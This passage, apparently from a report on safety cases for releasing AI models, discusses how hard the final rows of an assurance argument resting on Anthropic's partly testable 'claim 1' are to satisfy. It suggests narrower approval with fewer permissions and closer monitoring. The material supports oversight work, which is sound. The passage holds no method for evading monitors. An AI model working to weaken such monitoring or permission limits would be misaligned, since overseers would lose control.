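The developer can usually fix a fault in the leaves by correcting the record or repeating the test. The last two rows are much harder to satisfy. Read strictly, they might stop many releases, because so much of Anthropic's argument depends on claim 1, which can be tested only in part. A developer that finds this too strict could seek approval for a more limited use, with fewer permissions and closer monitoring, so that less depends on claims nobody can yet check.
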